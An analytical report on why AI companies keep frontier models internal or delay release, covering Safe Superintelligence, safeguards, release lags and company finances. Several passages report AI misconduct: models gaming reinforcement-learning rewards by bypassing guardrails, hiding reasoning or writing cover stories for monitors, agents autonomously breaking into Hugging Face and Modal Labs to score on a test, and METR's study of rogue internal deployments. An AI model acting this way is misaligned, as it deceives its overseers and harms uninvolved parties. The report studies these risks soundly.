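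The commenter considered an outcome with five advanced projects and no sellers "moderately unlikely", reasoning that a basic service might be cheap to set up and that the first company to sell could keep an advantage after others caught up, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The commenter added that a service doesn't usually go unsold when one company could profit from it. One of the paper's writers objected that any of the five could start selling at any time, and that companies can't rely on investment forever.

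The commenter's example better describes a newcomer deciding whether to enter the market. It is a poor description of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already compete with one another and have already paid to build their sales operations, so adding another model costs them less than starting from nothing. Brookings cites an estimate that the three held almost 90% of a $37 billion market for business customers at the end of 2025.

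### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has tried to operate without a commercial product for as long as possible. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to release nothing before then.

Sutskever explained the appeal of this plan in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Companies that sell products have to join what he called a "rat race", which forces them to make difficult trade-offs. They also use much of their compute to serve customers, employ large engineering and sales teams, and devote some of their research to product features. He argued that SSI could therefore put more into research, relative to its rivals, than the $3 billion it had raised by then would suggest.

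Patel, the interviewer, pointed to public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that larger companies divide their research among many more projects, and that SSI had enough compute to show whether its own ideas worked.

SSI has since become much better funded. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at about $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026, and its staff at roughly 50. Announcing the deal, Nvidia (2026) said that access to its next generation of machines would increase SSI's compute about tenfold.

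SSI had not released a model, product or paper by 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). Investors will evidently fund a famous researcher for years without sales. TechCrunch's *A new test for AI labs* describes funding as so plentiful that new AI companies can choose how seriously to pursue revenue.

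SSI does not show that keeping a model in-house is profitable. It has no product to earn money from, and when Patel asked how it would make any, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself". The public also has no good evidence that SSI has a research-capable model, so it may have nothing worth selling yet.

Sutskever also doesn't want to keep powerful AI internal forever. When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He said that SSI might release something earlier if superintelligence took longer than expected, or because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Even if SSI went straight to superintelligence, he expected to release it gradually. But the July announcement still described SSI as a company with "one goal and one product".

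Some of SSI's investors seem to want results sooner. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that some were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of Atreides, said SSI would launch its first model within days, but no launch followed. In November FutureSearch gave a 5% chance that SSI would release or announce any model, product or research demonstration before the end of the year. Its longer-term forecast gave a 42% chance that SSI would still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

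FutureSearch thinks SSI's $8 billion protects it from commercial pressure for now. How long that lasts depends on what it spends on its new machines. If SSI spent on research as fast as OpenAI did just before GPT-5, and still had no sales, it would need new investors within a year.

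## The view that some models should be held back whatever the cost

On this view, a company should keep a sufficiently dangerous model from the public even at the risk of ruin, whether or not selling it would be more profitable. This is mainly a claim about what companies ought to do. Some people who hold it also make a separate prediction about what will happen: companies will come to base the decision on danger, because staff and executives will become too worried to go ahead with a release.

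### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published an investigation for which Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. People in and around both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

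Mills describes two technical reasons for the alarm. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many approaches to a task and receives a reward when it passes a test. They may bypass safety guardrails to earn the reward. The second is that models show less of their reasoning. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by having a model write out its thinking before it acted. According to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning altogether or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

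Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. In these statements, neither spokesperson disputed that the debate is going on.

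The investigation contains no test results and no independent measurements of how capable the models are or how often they deceive a monitor. Its sources are anonymous, some work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean a small minority or most of the staff. It is good evidence of a serious internal argument but weak evidence about the models.

Companies can also gain from frightening claims about their products. When Amodei proposed in June that government should be able to block dangerous releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call the proposal a marketing ploy or an attempt to lock in Anthropic's dominance. That suspicion applies less to Mills' sources, some of whom were accusing their own executives.

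Evidence from outside the investigation is mixed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, performs better but is also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). METR, with which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The models that worried people in November may well be stronger than the July models.

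### The argument from untrusted safeguards

Once a model is capable enough, a single safeguard failure could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a hospital's computers, whereas a failure in a weaker model matters little because the user learns little that a search engine would not have supplied. If a developer can't show that its safeguards work on a model that capable, it should keep access narrow, because each new group of users adds to the chance of disaster.

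A hypothetical example shows how quickly the risk grows with wider access. Suppose a safeguard classifier misses one dangerous request in 10,000. Under restricted access, a few vetted organisations send a total of 100 such requests a year, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. On general release, the public sends 100,000 a year, and the company should expect ten to get through. To bring the risk back down to 1%, the classifier would have to miss only one request in 10 million. To be 95% confident that it was that accurate, testers would have to send it about 30 million dangerous requests and see no misses.

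Real failures also come in clusters, because a person who finds a way past a classifier can publish it. Some failures have nothing to do with attackers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the contractor chats.

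A company may not know how dangerous its model is. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 and said that it had less confidence in its assessment than in earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

On this view, the company should accept any loss, however large, to avoid a pandemic. By waiting, it would lose mostly its investors' money, while the victims of a pandemic would include people who had never used the model and would get no compensation from its sales.

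The weak point of this reasoning is that investors aren't the only people who lose when a model is held back. If the model could have found a drug, the delay also harms patients who needed it, and they took no part in the decision either. Holding a model back "whatever the cost" is much harder to defend when it harms other people's health than when it only reduces a company's revenue.

Limited products might reduce what outsiders lose when a model is held back. Mills writes that some people following the debate would like frontier intelligence to remain inside the top companies, with outsiders getting access through products for enterprise work, science, mathematics and other fields. Unlike restricted access, which limits who can use a model, these products limit what users can do with it. The most extreme version is to publish the results and keep the model private, which is roughly what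 Anthropic did with its proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI did with solutions to hundreds of other problems. This works for a theorem, which is equally useful to everyone once somebody has proved it, but it would be far less useful to a hospital that needs answers about its own patients.

Holding a model back also delays the spread of its abilities for only a limited time. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Delaney and Acharya call such a period an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare for new abilities before they spread. The buffer would last longer if every company observed it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Greg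 Brockman, OpenAI's president, want AI companies to agree on the limits that OpenAI has called for, with safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

### The objection that an internal model is still dangerous

Critics who want to slow or stop training think that holding models back from sale does not reduce the worst danger. They argue that a model that can deceive its monitors does the most harm inside the company, where it has the most access.

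The Hugging Face breach supports this view. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, acting autonomously, attacked Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Neither company had any part in the test, and keeping the model off the market did not protect them. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training.

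METR studied the same danger more systematically in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it robust against serious efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

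Some insiders have drawn the stronger conclusion. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for a coordinated slowdown. Even Ball, who had argued strongly against delaying releases, wrote that a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

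Someone who wants to hold models back can accept nearly all of this. The dangers of a model inside the company don't justify adding the danger of public misuse. But the objection does show that withholding a model is only part of a safety policy, and that withholding it could do harm if doing so made the company or the public feel safe.

Whether a company should also stop training is a harder question, because stopping would hurt it far more than withholding a model from customers. It can still use a withheld model to keep up with its rivals, but it falls behind them if it stops training. The Trump administration applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that the United States can't pause because China won't. Keeping up is much of the appeal of internal-only use for a company that fears both its model and its competitors. Critics distrust internal-only use because it lets the dangerous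 work continue.

A joint slowdown would remove that disadvantage. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement that, according to Fortune (2026), asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. This request is much weaker than Gao's or Coxon's warnings would suggest, and a company could support it without pausing its own training.

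### The objection from concentration of power

The opposite complaint is that holding a model back from the public gives too much power to the few people who have it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues this in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, and he expects the first company that has it to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. He thinks the company's leaders would keep it secret because they would fear a public backlash and would not want to spur on competitors or give the authorities a reason to stop them.

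A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo notes that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued, and concluded that the test was safe. He expects people on an AGI project to have arguments with equally high stakes, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

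He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. If it does obey them, they will have unprecedented power, and even well-meaning leaders may be tempted to use it, for instance to avoid trial for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought openness would set off a race that someone would win by neglecting safety. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that the Chinese government would find out whatever American companies did. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

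Some evidence suggests that early access is an advantage. In a post quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, wrote that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said staff became so much more productive that OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by six months.

Outside scrutiny is also limited. For their October review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's own report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In the exercise with four companies, any of them could have withdrawn silently partway through. METR, which needs good relations with the companies to do this work, admits that it sometimes left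 out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment.

But outsiders can examine a model that is not on sale. Kokotajlo, who doesn't ask for general release, proposes that companies publish their internal models' best test scores once these pass some threshold, along with a public argument that the models are safe. Companies would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model in internal use. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous model off the market could agree to all of this, since the researchers would never receive the weights.

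Stix and colleagues and Kokotajlo still disagree about which outsiders to trust. Stix and colleagues would share critical safety information with a small group, including government agencies and cleared employees. Kokotajlo would probably find that too narrow. In his scenario, the company brings the president in early, and the White House then treats anyone who raises the alarm as a traitor. His own plan is more vulnerable to leaks. He has a response to the concern about China, but rival American companies presumably can't spy on each other as well as a state can, so they would learn more than China would from what he wants published. He says he is not confident in the details.

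General release would spread power less than it seems, because using a model heavily takes a lot of compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a research run at Anthropic with what an ordinary subscriber could do. The run produced 31 million tokens, the words and word fragments that companies charge for, in about 36 hours. A subscriber paying $200 a month could get about 3 million in that time. The comparison is a little unfair, since a business could buy 31 million tokens for roughly $1,250 at list prices if the model were on sale. Very few customers, though, could pay for thousands of such runs at once. After release, everyone would know what the model can do, but the largest companies could still do much more with it.

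### Whether danger has decided so far

In August, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, a strong model that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. This looks like a decision to withhold the model permanently, but the company gave Axios a routine explanation, that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to sell. Anthropic also probably gave up little by holding this one back. Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, a much smaller gain than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, according to thezvi's analysis in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

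In two other cases, companies cited danger as the reason for limiting or delaying a release. Axios (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of companies until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. The restriction lasted about two months. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, then released it in September. Fear of misuse delayed both releases, and each company went on to sell a version of its model with stronger safeguards.

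## How long strong models have stayed internal, and what ended the wait

AI companies announce when a model goes on sale, but rarely when their staff started using it. Outsiders usually learn that a model exists when the company launches it or publishes a result from it, so most known gaps between internal use and release are minimums. Maheshwari and colleagues say that companies normally test and refine a model internally for weeks or months before a possible release. The cases in the table mostly fit that description. A dash means a step has not happened or has no known date.

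| Model | Internal use | Restricted access | General release | Stated reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | From about September 2022 | – | March 2023 | Safety work came first |
| Mathematical Olympiad model (OpenAI) | By July 2025 | – | – | Experimental; a public version needed more polish |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | – | – | 11 December 2025 | The model was ready after months of work |
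| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | From 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | Its hacking ability was too dangerous for general release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Before 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | Safeguards had become strong enough |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | – | June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | The government had apparently asked for limits |
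| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By 1 August 2026 | – | September 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability |
| Navier–Stokes model (OpenAI) | By 1 September 2026 | – | Promised "soon" in November 2026 | OpenAI was working to release it responsibly |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | By 28 October 2026 | By 28 October 2026 | – | – |
| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | By November 2026 | – | – | Anthropic paused general releases to improve its classifiers |

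These cases are a biased sample, because companies publicise an unreleased model when it has done something impressive or alarming, while a model that spends three uneventful weeks in-house before launch leaves little public record. The companies also supplied most of the reasons in the last column. A stated reason can be true and still leave out a commercial one, so it has to be compared with what the company did and what else was happening at the time.

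### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Mythos class, a tier of models above its Opus line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports early signs in training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before staff could use it widely, to get some assurance that it would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February.

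During testing, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, it announced the model and gave access to a group of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It said the model's hacking ability was the main reason for not making it generally available. Anthropic noted that its safety policy did not require this decision, which left the company free to reverse it.

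Anthropic may not have been entirely free to choose April. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a data leak had exposed the model's existence in March. The leak gave Anthropic a reason to discuss the model, but not to give anyone access to it.

The Mythos class reached general release nine weeks later, on 9 June, with Claude Fable 5. This was 15 weeks after its first internal use.

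The 15-week figure applies to the class, not to any one model. Mythos Preview never had a general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the model behind both as a new one. Staff used a near-final version in their coding work before the launch, but it is unclear for how long. Fable 5's release lag could be much shorter than 15 weeks.

The new model was only a little stronger than the old one. It scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, and the margins of error overlap. Except on topics its safeguards blocked, Fable 5 therefore gave the public roughly what Anthropic's staff had been using in the spring.

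Anthropic says it released the model in June because the safeguards were ready. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Decent evidence supports this explanation. When Anthropic previewed the Mythos class, it said that wider access would depend on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. ITPro reported that the company was testing new cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 4.7, a weaker model, and that the results could shape a public release of Mythos. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets past the safeguards.

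But "ready" was a judgement, and Anthropic could have set a stricter standard. At the launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing. Three days later, the US government issued the directive that took Fable 5 off the market for a time. According to Anthropic, the government did so after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The safeguards explain why the release did not come in April, but not fully why Anthropic preferred June to, say, September.

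Money is one possible reason. Nolan pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. A company about to approach investors would like to have its best work on sale. Fable 5 also cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. This evidence is circumstantial, since a stock market listing and a model launch both take months to prepare and can easily fall in the same fortnight by chance.

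There is less evidence that a rival forced the release. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark the company reported. In April, Anthropic had expected others to need 6 to 18 months to release something similar to Mythos Preview, and it released Fable 5 two months later. It may still have worried about a rival close behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached its first outside customers in the same month as Fable 5's release.

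Fable 5's price per token was less than half that of Mythos Preview. If the prices reflect the cost of running each model, Anthropic may have needed a cheaper version before it could serve millions of people. In that case, it could not easily have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, even with perfect safeguards.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic was unwilling to release a Mythos-class model until safeguards were ready, and that it then had commercial reasons not to wait much longer. The first claim is much better supported than the second.

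### GPT-5.6 and Astra

OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release on 9 July, days after Anthropic had relaunched Fable 5. Axios expected the launch to intensify competition between the leading developers (*GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*, 2026). Access to both models had been limited in June because of the government, and the end of those limits explains the timing at least as well as rivalry does.

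Astra is a clearer case of a company waiting while a strong competitor was on sale. On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each at least a decade old. It published 249 pages of manuscripts, but the model was not yet available to customers, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026). General release followed in September, so the lag was at least a month, and probably a good deal longer, since OpenAI needed time to run the model on the problems and write up the results.

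OpenAI held Astra back over its possible hacking ability even though Fable 5 was on the market throughout August. This suggests that a strong rival product alone isn't enough to force an immediate release.

Some internal models are never candidates for sale. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the model that broke into Hugging Face was an "internal-only research prototype", and that the company had since deactivated it and restricted access to it. Its internal use ended because of an accident. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for not selling Model 2. A company that trains dozens of models and sells a few can truthfully say that it never meant to sell most of them, so outsiders can't easily tell an ordinary experiment from a strong model that the company has decided to keep.

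### The mathematics models

In September OpenAI used an internal system that customers could not use to settle one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that fluid motion, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years.

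Competition had a lot to do with how quickly it appeared. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, and word got around. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and then set its internal model to work on all the open ones. Its agents had the answer 88 hours later. Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt only after hearing about his and Alpöge's work.

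OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster publish first or write the paper on its result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author, because he works for a competitor.

OpenAI went from a rumour to a published proof in a week but kept the model in-house. Rivalry sped up the announcement of what the model could do much more than it sped up the model's sale. A company can compete for prestige, staff and investors by publishing a model's results, so it has one less reason to release the model.

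A month later OpenAI used the same model for a much larger set of results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it was "working to responsibly release" the model. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's product for heavy users, though the Navier–Stokes proof took far more, with about 10,000 agents working together. So the cost of running the model was probably not the main obstacle to selling it, at least for problems of ordinary size.

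In early November, Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that the model behind that proof was the next generation of GPT and would come out soon, according to *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He said people were already using the same abilities to design new materials and turbines. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* called it a new frontier model for the hardest projects and emphasised professional work, coding and lower cost.

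It is unclear whether this is the model Altman meant. If it is, it stayed internal for at least two and a half months before release. If not, the model he meant has been internal since at least 1 September and is still unreleased. The latter seems more likely, because Mills' sources were still describing far more powerful unreleased models at OpenAI on 24 November.

OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime. It lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, a worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. These launches suggest that a company can relieve much of the commercial pressure by improving its second-best models and lowering their prices while keeping its best one in-house.

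A long wait has followed a mathematical success before. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that the public would not get that level of reasoning any time soon. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, later promised "a much better version" within months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. He said that a public release now has to be highly polished, and that OpenAI had never released a model for one narrow purpose.

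Tworek attributes the wait to product work rather than to danger or strategy. A research model may be superb at proofs but slow, expensive or poor at ordinary requests, and turning it into a product takes months. The public then gets a successor instead, as it did with the Mythos class, and the original has no release date.

Anthropic has not yet released the research version of Claude that produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its pause on general releases continues. Its next model is due in January and may or may not be that version. If it is, the release will come at least two months after the proof.

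Google instead gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis on 28 October. Restricting access gives a company the publicity of having the best model before it has to serve the general public or protect against misuse by them. Google released another new model, Gemini 4 Neon, to ordinary customers on 18 November.

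### Longer waits and hurried releases

Long waits have happened before. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi compares Mythos Preview with GPT-2, the only earlier model he counts as initially kept from the public. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, released smaller versions first, and published the full model nine months later, in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. OpenAI had no commercial AI service at the time, so it lost little by waiting.

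OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, and said it spent that time making the model safer. The company was under more commercial pressure by then, but it had no close rival. It launched ChatGPT on an older model in November 2022, and the app gained users extremely fast while GPT-4 was still internal.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to launch. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition, while OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations could be true, but one person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months, so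 a test lasting a few days would have to be much better to find them.

The Financial Times story shows rivalry shortening the period a company sets aside for safety tests, which may be only part of the time staff have the model before its release.

The most direct evidence that a rival hurried a release comes from December 2025. Google had launched Gemini 3 in mid-November, and several news organisations reported that Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff on 1 December. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. A few days later, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 forward from later in December because of Google. OpenAI released it on 11 December, a month after GPT-5.1.

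Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason for launching it that week. Her account conflicts with The Verge's less than it seems to, because a company can only bring forward a model that is almost finished. The memo is still stronger than most of the evidence about other releases, since Altman wrote it for his own staff and not to justify the launch in public. It suggests that competition from a rival brought the launch forward by perhaps a week or two, but not that OpenAI had been planning to keep GPT-5.2 internal.

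Rivalry has therefore had smaller known effects on release timing than safety concerns have. Competition appears to have moved GPT-5.2's release by days or weeks, while worries about misuse held back Mythos-class models for months. The difference may partly reflect what companies disclose, since they like to announce that they delayed a model for safety but seldom admit that they rushed one.

The wait before release also hasn't shortened steadily as competition has grown. GPT-4 waited six months and tests were hurried in 2025, but in 2026, with more competition than ever, the Mythos class took 15 weeks and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model has taken at least ten. Closer competition pushes companies to release sooner, but models have also become more dangerous, which pushes companies to wait longer.

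### What a lag means for ability

If ability doubles in time *D*, a release lag of *L* gives a company's staff a 2^(*L*/*D*)-fold head start.

METR gives a recent value for *D* in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks.

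With that doubling time, the lags in the table of releases imply roughly these gaps. The last column shows the level staff would have, assuming a public level of 27 hours.

| Release lag | Case with a similar lag | Factor | Staff's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | GPT-6 Astra, at the least | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| 3.5 months | Mythos class | 2.0 | 53 hours |
| 6 months | GPT-4 | 3.2 | 86 hours |

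For the Mythos class, for example, the calculation is 2^(3.5/3.6), or just under 2. A company with a steady lag of that length would have an internal model that could handle tasks about twice as long as the best model it sold could.

The same lag used to leave the public less far behind. METR earlier estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, GPT-4's six-month lag would have left the public behind by a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.2. A company could therefore release every model faster than OpenAI released GPT-4 and still have a larger head start over its customers than OpenAI had. To keep the gap at 1.8 with today's doubling time, it would have to cut the lag to about three months.

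These factors are rough, partly because the formula assumes smooth progress, but models arrive in jumps. In May, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview while ordinary customers had an Opus model, and the gap was wide. On 9 June it nearly closed for most topics, unless Anthropic already had a much better model internally. The factor is at best an average over a period that includes both the wide gap and the narrow one.

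The starting date is also hard to define. Staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic spent some of the 15 weeks finishing the model and training its successor. Counting from the first internal version therefore overstates how long Anthropic had a model it could have sold. For OpenAI's models, the lag is probably understated, because their first known dates come from announcements of results and staff must have had the models earlier.

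METR's measure covers mostly software tasks, and its newer tasks have checkable answers. Progress may be slower in work where success is harder to define. A 50% success rate is also low for many uses. A customer who needs a model to be right 99 times in 100 can rely on it only for much shorter tasks, and the gap could be larger or smaller at that level of reliability than at 50%.

A model that handles tasks twice as long does not make its owner's research twice as fast. In June, when its staff already had Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that AI was helping its work meaningfully but was well short of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. Most of the gain was in doing engineering work, and much less in deciding which research to do.

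## Whether companies can afford to wait: revenue, rivals and investors

A company that holds back its best model has to rely on its older ones for revenue. How long it can do so depends on how much cash it has, how fast it spends it and how quickly customers leave for better models. OpenAI and Anthropic are useful to compare because they sell similar products and had almost the same amount of cash before Anthropic went public in November, but OpenAI loses far more money. If a shortage of money forces companies to sell their strongest models, OpenAI should be the first to do so.

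### What the two companies earn and spend

OpenAI's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the figure had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below the company's plan. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had forecast, and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet.

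OpenAI's sales have grown quickly since last year, but so have its losses. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its operating loss was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026). Revenue that quarter reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. 杨 (2026) reports in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* that the adjusted operating loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%.

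OpenAI is a private company, so most of these figures come from leaks. It would not tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate, and in September it gave investors a figure nearly $20 billion lower than the one it had given them a month earlier.

Anthropic's figures are firmer because it had to file a detailed prospectus, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It filed the public version on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the second. In the third quarter of 2025 it had been only $1.4 billion.

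Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the charity charges and share-based pay, it made a profit equal to 15% of revenue, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

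Anthropic has spent very little of what investors gave it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, points out that only two companies other than banks, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June. The November flotation raised $81 billion, though some of that presumably went to existing shareholders selling their own shares.

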